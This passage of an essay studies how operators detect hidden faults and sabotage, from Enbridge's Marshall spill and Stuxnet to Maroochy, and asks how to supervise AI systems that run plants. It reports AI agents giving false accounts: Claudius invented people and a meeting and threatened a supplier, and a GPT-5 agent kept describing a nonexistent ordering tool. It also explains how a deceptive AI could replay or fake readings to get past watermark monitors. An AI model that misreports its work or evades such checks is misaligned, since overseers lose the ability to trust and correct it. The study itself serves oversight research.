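Enbridge's leak-detection software used pressures, temperatures and other measurements to estimate how much oil should be flowing through each section, then compared the estimate with flow meter readings. If too much oil was missing, it raised an alarm, which an analyst in the control center had to interpret. Within minutes of the rupture, the analyst on duty attributed the alarm to column separation.

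Column separation occurs when the pressure in part of a pipeline falls so low that some of the oil turns to vapor. The vapor forms a gap in the column of liquid, typically where the pipe crosses high ground. When the pumps start again, new oil first fills the gap, so for a while an operator sees low pressure and less oil leaving the pipe than entering it.

A rupture produces the same signs. Enbridge's software could not distinguish the two, because the space left by escaped oil also appeared as column separation. Controllers knew that the software was unreliable whenever column separation was present. The analyst's diagnosis therefore became a reason to disregard further leak alarms. During the night, another analyst called an alarm "false" for this reason.

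The explanation was plausible. One analyst told investigators that column separation accounted for about three of every five calls in a typical shift. Few of the controllers had ever dealt with a rupture, and their training simulator did not reproduce the leak-detection alarms. A pump station at Niles, upstream of Marshall, was also out of service while an inspection device traveled through the pipe. No one had adjusted the software for this, so the staff had another harmless explanation for strange readings.

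But other evidence pointed to a leak. The ground around Marshall is fairly flat, and in the previous year controllers had attributed only three alarms on Line 6B to column separation, none of them near Marshall. The best evidence came from the first restart. A vapor gap eventually fills, and a shift lead estimated that this would take about 20 minutes. After nearly an hour, the pressure leaving the Marshall station had not exceeded 3 pounds per square inch, compared with as much as 486 just before the accident. The operator was pumping in 396,000 gallons an hour, but only about 71,000 gallons had reached Sarnia since the restart.

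Suppose the controllers had initially put the odds of a rupture at 1 to 99, and thought that a vapor gap would fail to close in the expected time on one occasion in ten. A ruptured pipe would always fail to regain pressure, so a failed restart would be ten times as likely with a rupture as with a gap. By Bayes' rule, a failed restart should then have raised their odds of a rupture tenfold.

odds after the first failed restart = (1/99) × 10 = 10/99, or about a 9 percent chance of a rupture

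If a second failed restart counted as equally strong new evidence, it would raise the chance of a rupture to about 50 percent. The starting numbers are only illustrative, but even a 9 percent chance of a broken oil pipeline is a good reason to send someone to look. However, alarms that a vapor gap and a rupture were equally likely to cause should not have changed the odds. A plausible innocent explanation delays detection because alarms can keep arriving for hours without counting against it, and the people who believe it can reasonably feel that nothing new has happened.

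Enbridge had rules that should have stopped the pumping sooner. In 1991, its controllers had attributed signs of a rupture in Minnesota to column separation and faulty instruments, and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour. The company then required operators to shut a line down if they could not explain abnormal conditions within ten minutes. During the first restart at Marshall, a shift lead instead used a draft procedure that started the ten minutes only after the estimated time to fill the gap in the oil column. The operator kept pumping even after that estimated time had passed. Another procedure required staff to treat a volume difference of more than 10 percent as a confirmed leak. NTSB investigators learned that controllers had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit. Canada's National Energy Board also found that Enbridge had not followed approved procedures.

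Some of the staff suspected a leak. The night operator told a colleague in Sarnia that the line might have drained during the shutdown, "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." After the second restart, the operator told the same colleague that it looked like a leak and that "something about this feels wrong". The Sarnia operator told investigators about raising the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and the analyst, who dismissed it.

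The operator had the authority to keep the line shut, and the shift leads and an on-call supervisor could formally have stopped a restart too. But they all deferred to the analyst, whose job was to judge whether the alarms were valid, not to decide whether to pump. Their approvals could therefore all fail for the same reason, like the three sensors in one pipe. The supervisor's agreement to the second restart added no new evidence to the analyst's opinion.

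This may be the part of the accident most relevant to AI misbehavior. Companies could easily give the analyst's job to an AI system, since the job is to interpret complicated alarms quickly. A deceptive system would not have to alter any instruments. It could leave the alarms on and explain them away, most convincingly with an explanation that was usually true. The Marshall analysts were honest, and the operators' doubts still had no effect. Controllers could supervise a deceptive system better if they could test its explanations in a way it did not control, but the controllers at Marshall tested the analysts' explanation by pumping more oil.

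### What the shift changes did

Three shifts handled the rupture. When the first shift handed over at around 8 p.m., Enbridge did not require a written record of what the outgoing staff told their replacements. One of the incoming shift leads said nobody had mentioned the shutdown, the leak alarm or the planned restart. The incoming operator knew about the restart and the closed station at Niles but not about the alarms. The operator therefore expected a difficult start with low pressure and did not question the readings at Marshall. The Los Angeles Times' *NTSB report* (2012) also described the shift changes as adding to the confusion.

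The alarm had disappeared from the screen by then. It cleared within minutes of the rupture because the line had stopped, and without flow the software had no imbalance to measure. Anyone who arrived later had to learn about it from a colleague or from the records.

The second handover, around 8 a.m., had mixed effects. The night staff passed on their diagnosis, and the analyst who had first suggested column separation came back on duty. But the new operator questioned the missing oil, went through the earlier data and found the sudden pressure drop at Marshall from the evening before, which led to the 10:16 call about sending someone to walk the line. Finding the drop took about as long as the night shift had taken to pump most of the oil out. A newcomer can notice what a tired crew has stopped questioning, if the old data are available and accurate.

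### Would someone on site have changed the outcome?

Neither investigation tested this directly, but the timings allow some guesses.

Whether a person at Taum Sauk would have noticed the overflow depends on where they were and when they looked. Someone in the power station, roughly 800 feet below the reservoir, would probably have noticed nothing. In the dark, a guard at the top would have had to spot water coming over a few low sections of a wall more than a mile long. A guard who saw it at once would have had about eight minutes to get the pump stopped. Even then, it is uncertain whether the embankment would have survived, because it was steep and full of fine material that washed away easily.

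A person with a flashlight would have been more useful half an hour before the overflow. With one pump running, the water near the top rose about a foot every 15 minutes, so at 4:37 a.m. it should have been around two feet below the lowest part of the wall, or slightly further below because both pumps were still running and the water was rising faster. The display showed it more than five feet below. Someone who compared the two and telephoned Bagnell Dam could almost certainly have prevented the collapse. The September overflow supports this, because staff lowered the water after workers saw the overflow. Daytime staff alone could also have found the error by comparing the water with the display each morning after pumping.

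At Marshall, people nearby noticed the smell of oil long before the operators in Edmonton knew of the spill. A gas utility sent a technician at 8:56 p.m. after a report of a smell. Firefighters responded to a 9:25 call and checked industrial buildings and several pipeline facilities with a combustible gas detector, which would probably have registered the oil only very close to the source. They found nothing and left at 10:54 p.m. When an employee of a local business called about the smell at 11:33, the dispatcher sent nobody, explaining that firefighters had already been there. Seven more calls followed over the next 14 hours. The Los Angeles Times reported that many residents did not know there was a pipeline near the town.

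Having people in the area was not enough, because the firefighters smelled something but were looking for natural gas, and the controllers had evidence of a leak but did not ask anyone in Marshall. Someone with both pieces of information would have had a much easier search, since the break was 0.6 miles from the Marshall pump station. Enbridge had a maintenance shop in the town, and one of its employees confirmed the oil 24 minutes after the outside call.

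If someone from that shop had found the oil before the 4:04 a.m. restart, about 160,000 gallons would have escaped instead of 843,000. That is still a large spill, and the evidence does not show how much of it had left the pipe before an employee could have arrived. A worker also might not have found the break at night in a wetland. When the shift lead proposed a search at 10:16 a.m., both restarts had already happened, and searching then could have saved at most about an hour.

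The regional manager turned down that search partly because nobody had called Enbridge. The manager said, "If it's a rupture someone's going to notice that," and added that people would smell it. People had noticed it for more than 12 hours, but they had called 911 and the gas company. The NTSB concluded that the control center had mistaken the lack of calls for evidence that the pipe was intact. A lack of calls would be even weaker evidence at an unstaffed site with no neighbors, because nobody would be there to call.

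The worker who finally called Edmonton on Enbridge's emergency line had gone to Marshall because of the complaints about gas. Unlike the firefighters, the worker saw the oil and guessed that it came from Enbridge's pipeline.

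## Natanz, Maroochy and Bremanger: hidden interference with plants

Sabotage cases are the closest precedent for an AI system controlling machinery while hiding what it does. The comparison is imperfect because a saboteur must first gain access to the controls, which an AI system running a plant already has.

### The centrifuges at Natanz

In the late 2000s, malicious software known as Stuxnet interfered with the computers that controlled the centrifuges at Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in central Iran. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) worked out from the code what the attackers were trying to do. The effect of the attack is less certain, because Langner had no information on how many controllers the software infected, and the centrifuge breakages at Natanz could have had another cause.

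The software contained two attacks. The overpressure attack raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them in a loop to the control room screens and the alarm software throughout the attack. In 2009 the attackers switched to a cruder rotor-speed attack, which ran about once a month and lasted either 15 or 50 minutes. It suspended the program that normally updated the speed readings, so a display would have kept showing the last normal value. It did not replay recorded readings, although most published accounts say it did.

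At Buncefield, someone could have noticed a problem because the level reading stopped changing while the tank was filling. At Natanz, a frozen speed reading looked normal because a centrifuge is supposed to spin at a constant speed.

Natanz had people in the control room and maintenance staff in the centrifuge hall. Langner thinks the staff in the hall could have heard the rotor-speed attack. In one version of the attack, at least 164 centrifuges slowed from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 120 and then sped up again. Experienced workers would have noticed the change in sound, but only if they had taken off their protective headsets. Langner infers this from the speeds, not from the testimony of anyone who worked there.

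Staff at Natanz could see that centrifuges were breaking, but they were used to that. The design was obsolete, and Iran had never run it reliably. Iranian engineers had built a protection system that isolated a failing centrifuge and kept the others going. The control room screen showed each isolated machine as a grey dot among green ones, and grey dots appear in official press photographs from 2008. Langner argues that the attackers took advantage of these routine failures by wearing rotors out early instead of destroying hundreds at once, which the engineers could have traced to its cause fairly easily.

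In February 2011, Joby Warrick reported in The Washington Post that UN nuclear inspectors' cameras at Natanz had recorded workers hauling away crates of broken equipment. Over about six months from late 2009, Iran removed more than a tenth of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges and brought in hundreds of new ones. This independent record clearly showed the scale of the replacements, but not why the machines had failed.

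The cause came to light by accident, outside Iran. The rotor-speed version of Stuxnet could copy itself between computers, and contractors who worked at Natanz carried it on their laptops to other clients. VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, found it in 2010. Somebody had submitted a sample of the earlier version to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Langner thinks the earlier version might never have been discovered if the attackers had not released the newer, more conspicuous one.

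Within hours of getting the software into a laboratory, Langner's team noticed that an infected monitoring computer was contacting the controllers every five seconds to request data that should not have been there. Engineers at Natanz could have found the same traffic, but they would first have needed a reason to suspect the control system rather than the centrifuges.

### The sewage pumps of Maroochy Shire

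Maroochy Shire, a district on the coast of Queensland, Australia, had 142 unstaffed sewage pumping stations, which exchanged messages with a central computer by radio. A contractor, Hunter Watertech, had just installed the control system. The company's site supervisor, Vitek Boden, resigned in December 1999, and the local council rejected his job application in January. He then drove around the district with stolen equipment, sending the stations false commands.

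At Maroochy, pumps ran continually or stopped without warning. Some alarms went off for no reason, while others never reached the central computer. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), nearly two months passed before investigators confirmed, on 16 March 2000, that a person was responsible. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, follow the court records and date the offences from 9 February, which would make the delay five weeks.

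The staff had good reason to blame the equipment, because the system was new and had produced up to three or four faults a day before the trouble started. They suspected installation errors, poorly written software, or interference from a neighboring control system. Hunter Watertech reinstalled and checked everything, but the faults continued. Workers also inspected pipes and valves at pumping stations and found nothing wrong, because the false commands were coming from somewhere else.

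The control system had no logging, so in early February Hunter Watertech installed a program that recorded all the radio traffic. One of its employees, Yager, traced the corrupt messages to pumping station 14, drove there, and found it working properly with no sign of tampering. Yager then changed the station's identification number to 3, so any later message from "station 14" had to be false. Such messages kept arriving. On 16 March Yager blocked them briefly, until the intruder switched to the number 1.

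Crawford (2006), in *Utility hack led to security overhaul*, reported that Mark Tripcony, the water service's operations coordinator, remembered a different turning point. Around 11 one night, an engineer changing settings at pumping stations noticed that somebody was changing them back. This went on for about half an hour. Abrams and Weiss also cite Robert Stringfellow, the civil engineer in charge, who recalled that settings kept changing in ways the system could not have produced by itself.

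Both turning points came when staff changed something and watched the result. A worn pump would not have undone an engineer's work within minutes, and a faulty station would have sent its messages under its new number. The earlier fault reports, like the alarms at Marshall, fitted both an innocent explanation and the true one. An AI system that wanted its interference to look like a fault could wait until the engineer had gone home before changing the engineer's settings.

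Discovering an intruder did not stop the attacks. Ten days later, on 26 March, a station overflowed and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. The intrusions continued until police stopped Boden's car on 23 April and found the equipment. Faults did not return to normal levels until October. Meanwhile, the environmental regulator had been trying to prosecute the water service for the spills, and the service had to reveal that it suspected a hacker.

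At the trial, Boden argued that malfunctions or employees' mistakes could have produced some of the messages. Some strange messages had come from maintenance staff trying to repair the damage. The court convicted him on 30 counts and sentenced him to two years in prison. According to Queensland Judgments, the Court of Appeal set aside six of the convictions in 2002 but left the sentence in place.

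### An open valve at Bremanger

On 7 April 2025, intruders fully opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, western Norway, and it stayed open for four hours before anyone detected them. Hackread's *Norwegian Dam Valve Forced Open for Hours in Cyberattack* reports that this released an extra 497 litres of water a second into a riverbed that could take 20,000. About 7 million litres escaped, but the extra flow was so small relative to the river's capacity that it would have been easy to overlook from the bank. The dam mainly serves fish farming, according to Water Power Magazine. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025) reports that the owner noticed the problem the same day and told the authorities three days later.

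The intruders seem to have wanted attention, since a video of the incident appeared on the messaging service Telegram that day. The intrusion therefore probably went unnoticed for four hours because people weren't watching a minor dam closely, rather than because the intruders were skilled at concealment. In August the head of Norway's security police blamed Russian hackers, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in April* (2025).

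An alarm that went off whenever the valve was open further than the operator had ordered could have caught the intrusion quickly, provided the intruders could not switch it off. It would not help against an AI system that gave the orders itself, because the valve's position would match those orders.

### What operators lost sight of in Poland

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, they damaged equipment in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. Such substations normally have no staff. The farms continued to generate electricity, but the grid companies could no longer communicate with them or control them remotely.

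Losing contact with 30 sites is hard to miss, so this was not hidden interference. But the grid companies could also no longer see remotely what was happening inside the substations. In two cases the attackers had disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate them. To remote operators, a substation that had lost only its communications could have looked the same as one that had also lost this protection.

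A smaller attack the same morning fits the Maroochy pattern much better. A heat and power plant serving about 50,000 people lost its steam turbine and water treatment system at around 7 a.m. Contractors were doing maintenance, so staff assumed the contractors had made a mistake and reported the shutdown only for information. Over the next three months, investigators found that the attackers had explored the plant's network for a week before Christmas and were still connected when staff began repairs at about 7:30, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

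Staff quickly got the plant running again by resetting the controllers to their factory settings, and no customers lost heat. The reset was a sensible way to fix a malfunction, but it erased the controllers' logs, which held evidence of an attack. The attackers also wiped devices they had passed through. Investigators could reconstruct their route only because one router ran older software that kept its event log through a reset, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

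CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. Staff at the plant knew only about their own shutdown, and a contractor's error was a reasonable explanation for it. CERT Polska now urges companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. Such reports could also help expose an AI system that misbehaved at several sites, if people outside its control compared them.

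Automatic detection worked better at a larger heat plant that the attackers tried to sabotage. Security software there recognized and blocked their destructive program, although signs of an intruder went back to March.

### When there is no break-in to find

Staff had a harmless explanation available at each plant: fragile rotors at Natanz, a new control system at Maroochy, and contractors at work at the smaller Polish plant. The saboteurs in Poland may have struck during the contractors' work by luck, but an AI system that runs a plant could probably check the maintenance schedule and choose such a time.

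Investigators eventually found signs of a break-in in all three cases: malicious software on other companies' computers (Natanz), radio messages using a station number no longer in use (Maroochy), and login records on a router (Bremanger). An AI system with permission to run the plant would leave no such signs, because its commands would come from the right address with the right password and the log would list them as routine. Supervisors would have to judge from the plant's physical behavior whether the AI's reports were true.

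### Checking readings against a model

Engineers can do this by predicting a sensor's reading and comparing the prediction with the actual reading. They call the difference the residual.

residual = reported reading − predicted reading

Suppose a pump raises the level in a tank by 1 cm a minute, and the level gauge is typically off by about 1 cm. Some differences between the measured and predicted levels, called residuals, are therefore normal, and a program needs a rule for when they are too large. A common method is to divide each residual by the gauge's usual error, square it, and add up the last 30 squares.

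score = sum of (residual / usual error)² over 30 readings

When the gauge reads correctly and the model is accurate, the score averages 30, and an alarm set at 50.9 goes off falsely in about 1 of every 100 half-hour periods. If the gauge sticks, the residual grows by about 1 cm a minute, and the score will usually pass 50.9 within five minutes. This test could have exposed the frozen display at Buncefield.

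Now suppose that the tank has filled and a controller is holding it at 300 cm. An intruder records half an hour of genuine readings, then plays them back while draining the tank. The recording has the same average and the same random errors as live readings from a steady tank, so the score passes 50.9 and triggers the alarm about 1 percent of the time, as often as it would if no one were draining the tank.

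Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli, then at Carnegie Mellon University, analyzed this problem in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009). They considered plants in steady operation whose software corrects its predictions with each new reading. When a replay begins, the predictions differ slightly from the recording. In the simplest case, this difference changes by a fixed factor, *a*, with each new reading. The value of *a* depends on the plant and its control software.

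mismatch after *k* readings = *a*ᵏ × mismatch at the start

If *a* is 0.8, only about 1 percent of the mismatch remains after 20 readings, and the alarm rate returns to the false-alarm rate. If *a* is greater than 1, the mismatch grows until the test detects the replay. Engineers could in principle design a controller that makes *a* greater than 1, but they would have less freedom to design it to run the plant well.

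This test does not cover one weakness of the 21-second loop at Natanz. Real sensor errors never repeat exactly, so a program that compared each stretch of readings with the one before could have detected the loop. A longer recording would have made the repetition harder to detect, and an AI system could avoid repetition altogether by generating new random errors for every reading.

### A secret signal in the commands

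Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random change to each command. Engineers now call this change a physical watermark. In the tank example, the control software would run the pump slightly faster or slower than necessary, by an amount an intruder could not predict.

command sent = normal command + secret random change

The software that checks the readings knows each change and includes its effect in the prediction. If the gauge is honest, the residuals stay as small as before. A recording contains the effects of old changes, while the prediction contains the effects of new ones, so the two no longer match. If σ is the gauge's usual error and *s* is the typical effect of a change on the reading, both measured as standard deviations, then in a simplified version:

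variance of the residual during a replay = σ² + 2*s*²

The factor of 2 is there because the old and new effects are unrelated, so both add to the mismatch. If the usual error and the typical effect are both 1 cm, the variance rises from 1 to 3 and the average score from 30 to 90, well above the alarm level of 50.9.

| Typical effect of the watermark on the level | Chance that the alarm catches a half-hour replay |
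|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 0.5 cm | 28% |
| 1 cm | 97% |
| 2 cm | More than 99.9% |

These figures assume that each change affects only one reading. In a real tank the effects would linger, and Mo and Sinopoli's full equations account for this. A stronger watermark catches replays more reliably, but it also makes the plant run less smoothly, even when nobody is attacking it. That may matter much more for a fragile centrifuge than for a water tank.

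### Why the challenge has to come from outside

The watermark works only while it is secret from the suspect. An AI system that knew the secret change could calculate how an accurate gauge would respond and report that reading instead.

false reading = prediction including the secret change + invented random error

The residual would then contain only the invented error. If the AI gave that error the usual size, the alarm would go off 1 percent of the time, just as it would with no watermark. An AI that runs the pump has to know how fast to run it, so it would receive the secret change as part of the command. It might generate the change itself if the company had added watermarking to the AI's other tasks.

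The change therefore has to come from outside the AI system. For example, a separate device could open a small drain valve at random times without notifying the AI. Supervisors would then check whether the reported level dipped when it should.

A secret test can still fail if the AI sees the real readings before it passes them on. Suppose it has drained the tank by 40 cm and adds 40 cm to every true reading. When the separate valve opens, the true and reported levels both dip, so the AI passes the test without knowing about it. Supervisors therefore also need to receive the tank level through an independent channel, such as a gauge with its own cable to a computer that the AI cannot access. Nuclear inspectors follow a similar principle when they bring their own instruments.

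But supervisors with a gauge like that could read it and discover the missing 40 cm. The watermark would still help them check that the independent gauge was live and connected to the right tank, since someone could replay old readings on that cable too.

Yager's test at Maroochy worked in much the same way, without any mathematics. Yager changed a station's number without the intruder's knowledge, which exposed the false messages. The test stopped working once Yager started blocking those messages, because the intruder noticed that something had changed and picked another number. An AI system that managed the list of station numbers would have had the new number as soon as Yager made the change.

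## AI systems that run physical work and report on it

Companies and researchers have put AI systems in charge of cooling equipment, laboratory furnaces and small shops. Several of these systems gave false accounts of their work, and people caught the errors in very different ways. Most of the systems probably did not intend to deceive anyone.

### Google's data-center cooling

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for data center cooling equipment, which the operators vetted and applied themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators learned some useful practices from the system but found that applying its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They wanted the same energy savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the AI was controlling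 the cooling directly in several data centers, under the operators' supervision.

Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks (programs that learn patterns from data) predict how much energy different combinations of actions would use. The AI discards any action it cannot confidently rate as good, then chooses the combination that is predicted to use the least energy within safety limits set by the operators. It sends its commands to the data center, where a local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out.

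Suppose the local system allows cooling water between 7 and 15 degrees (the figures are invented). It would block a request from the AI for 18 degrees, whether the cause was a bug, a bad prediction or misbehavior, but it would allow a request for 14 degrees even if 10 would be wiser. The local check limits the damage the AI can do but does not ensure that permitted commands are good ones.

Operators can leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules on site then take over the cooling smoothly. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically stops using it and goes to a neutral state. Because a working alternative exists, an operator who suspects a problem can switch the AI off and lose only some electricity, whereas Enbridge's controllers could stop pumping only by stopping deliveries.

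Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. Even so, after nine months the cooling system was about 30 percent more energy efficient than it had been historically, up from 12 percent at launch. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured.

The AI that Gamble and Gao describe receives sensor readings and sends back commands, but it does not relay the readings to the operators. This avoids one of the worst arrangements for a supervisor, because if the AI let a room get too hot, the operators would presumably see the temperature rise on their own instruments. However, bad sensor readings, like those the bent pipe caused at Taum Sauk, could mislead the AI, the local system and the operators together.

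The AI's commands can also be hard to judge. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, called it "amazing" that the AI had learned to use winter weather to make the water colder than normal, which saved energy. A harmful command could look just as strange at first. The operators no longer vet every action, so they may notice an odd one only after the local system has carried it out. By then, as Bainbridge warned, they can judge only its results.

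It is unclear how much has changed since 2018. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes machine learning as running cooling across Google's data centers, but the 40 percent saving in cooling energy it quotes dates from the 2016 system. Readers cannot tell from that figure whether Google has widened the AI's limits.

### How the A-Lab judged its own products

An electricity meter shows whether a cooling system has succeeded. It is much harder to tell whether a furnace has made the right gray powder. At the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the United States, software made that judgment.

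*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes 17 days of experiments in the laboratory. The experiments aimed to make compounds that computer calculations predicted to be stable. Machine-learning models proposed recipes based on the scientific literature, and robots mixed the ingredients, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured it. The robots tried 353 recipes in all.

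The measurement used X-ray diffraction. Atoms in a crystal form a repeating arrangement that scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, so each crystalline substance produces a characteristic pattern of peaks. Two machine-learning models used the powder's pattern to estimate which substances it contained and in what proportions. Automated Rietveld refinement then checked their estimates by adjusting a structural model of each crystal until the calculated pattern fitted the measured one as closely as possible.

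If the target made up more than half the powder, the software counted the recipe as a success. Otherwise it used earlier results to choose another recipe, until one succeeded or it ran out of options. A wrong reading could therefore put a false success in the record and end attempts to make a compound that the laboratory had not made.

The paper originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. It reported two more after people reground some of the failed samples and heated them again.

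### What the outside chemists found

Robert Palgrave, a University College London chemist, raised "very serious problems" with the A-Lab's analysis soon after its publication in November 2023, according to Chemistry World. Leslie Schoop, a Princeton chemist, then joined him for a fuller study, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which examined all 43 compounds and concluded that none was new.

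Seven of the 43 were partial successes, in which the target made up less than half the powder. Leeman and colleagues found at least one error in 35 of the other 36.

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The crystal model fits the measured pattern very badly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
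| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

Many compounds had more than one error. The most common error involved the order of the atoms. The calculations behind the predictions assign each position in a crystal to one element, but in real crystals two similar metals often share the same positions at random. Such a disordered crystal may be a well-known material, even if nobody has made the ordered version.

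The A-Lab's target Mg₃NiO₄ was supposed to have magnesium and nickel in separate positions. That arrangement would have produced extra peaks, including one at about 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern lacked them. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the powder was an ordinary mixed crystal of magnesium and nickel oxides, which chemists had studied for years. This was one of the two compounds that needed human help, so people handled the sample and still misjudged it.

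The ordered and disordered versions of a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen have almost identical X-ray patterns, so a good match was very weak evidence that the laboratory had made the ordered one. The leak alarms at Marshall had the same weakness. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must also test whether known materials explain the data. The known material in this case is related to the pigment Naples Yellow, and the ancient Egyptians used tin-containing versions of it.

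Palgrave told Chemistry World that the automated refinement was at a "completely novice human level". Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had already responded to the initial criticism in December 2023. He maintained that the laboratory had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could analyze the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That aim is reasonable, but it does not help readers determine what the powders contained.

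The critics traced their data from the published graphs, so it was less precise than the original measurements, and they did not present their fits as definitive.

### How the dispute ended

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in an *Author Correction*, later accepted part of the criticism. They had meant, they wrote, that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. They then analyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, upheld 36 of the 40 and classified the other four as inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this new analysis. (These are not the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues counted, since the earlier list included the one that the correction removed.)

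The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. Most of the gap between 36 successes and no discoveries comes from this choice and from the meaning of "new". The laboratory may well have made most of its targets, by its own definition of success, without discovering anything.

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, still describe the A-Lab's success rate as disputed. They tried to make 34 other predicted compounds, and counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three compounds clearly passed. Another ten formed disordered versions, much as the critics had concluded the A-Lab's products did. The two success rates are not directly comparable because the targets and synthesis methods differed.

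People can make some of the same mistakes as the A-Lab's software. Di Gianluca and colleagues relied mainly on the databases to screen out known compounds, but when they searched more thoroughly afterward, they found that three of the compounds they had made were already in earlier papers. One database had labeled a compound "theoretical" although another already contained a record of it. The A-Lab had chosen its targets using the same kind of label.

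The X-ray patterns in the A-Lab paper's supplementary material contained the evidence against its conclusions, so outsiders could correct the software's interpretation without visiting the laboratory. Nobody has accused the software of hiding anything, but if it had altered the patterns to fit its conclusions, outsiders would have needed the powders to correct it. The A-Lab makes several grams of each sample, which another laboratory could measure again, provided someone had kept the samples and could identify them without the software's labels.

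### Claude's shop

The A-Lab's software produced measurements and classifications. Language models can also answer questions about what they have done. Their answers give supervisors more information, but can also mislead them.

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the AI agent (a model that can use tools to carry out tasks), nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers through the messaging service Slack. Claudius could not see or touch the goods. Employees of Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shop and could inspect it on request.

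Claudius invented several facts about the physical world. For a time it directed customers to send money to a payment account that did not exist. On 31 March it described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah", a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed out the error, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It later wrote that it had visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, to sign a contract in person. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

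None of this was hard to catch, because the Andon Labs employee knew who worked there and Anthropic's staff knew that a language model cannot wear a blazer. But Claudius's notes then described a meeting with Anthropic's security team, where someone supposedly explained that the episode was an April Fool's joke. The meeting never took place. An investigator with only the notes would have found an explanation for the strange messages, and would have had to ask the security team to learn that it was false.

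Anthropic could not fully explain the episode. It looks more like confusion than a plan, and it ended without anyone fixing it. A similar error could be more dangerous at an unstaffed site because it would seem less absurd. A message reporting that a technician named Sarah had inspected a valve on Monday would look normal.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the account of the second phase, reports that newer models and better tools made the business more successful. Claudius could now see what it had paid for its stock, and the weeks in which it lost money largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was requiring it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic still did not let Claudius make payments, so a person had to approve every purchase. Like Google's local control system, this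 limit was outside the AI.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash, partly to stop it giving away discounts and free goods. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic attributes the agents' shared blind spots to their running on the same underlying model. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent objected. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

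A plant might use one copy of a model to run its equipment and another to check the reports. Like the three sensors in one pipe at Taum Sauk, the two copies could easily make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other.

### Invented tools and colleagues

By August 2025, Andon Labs had agents based on six different models running seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that the agents sometimes gave customers false information, for instance about the status of an order. Usually the agent had lost track of the facts or failed to check them, and it apologized when someone corrected it.

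A few cases looked more like intentional deception. In one, an Andon Labs employee asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 how it was ordering from Amazon. The agent described an internal program that logged in, filled a shopping cart and waited for a person to approve the purchase. It had no such program. When the employee asked whether it was lying, the agent replied that the program ran on a separate server, so it did not appear in the agent's list of tools. When asked for details, the agent gave the program's name and listed its inputs. Even after the employee threatened to shut it down, the agent offered only to stop using the program and never admitted that the program did not exist.

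The employee could be confident because Andon Labs had built the system and knew what tools the agent had. The answers would have been quite convincing to someone without that knowledge. Each was more specific than the last, and one explained why the employee could find no trace of the program. An operator who questions an AI about a plant may know much less about the system than this employee did.

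Another agent, running on a smaller OpenAI model, invented a four-person pricing team, including a compliance officer. When an Andon Labs employee asked for their names, the agent noted in its written reasoning that it had no actual names and should not make up real ones, but then made up four. The reasoning exposed the invention, which was not obvious from the reply alone.

Andon Labs attributes nearly all the deception it found to attempts to please customers. That motive is less sinister than a plan to escape control, but an agent that invents a pricing team to reassure a customer might also reassure an operator by reporting an inspection that never happened.

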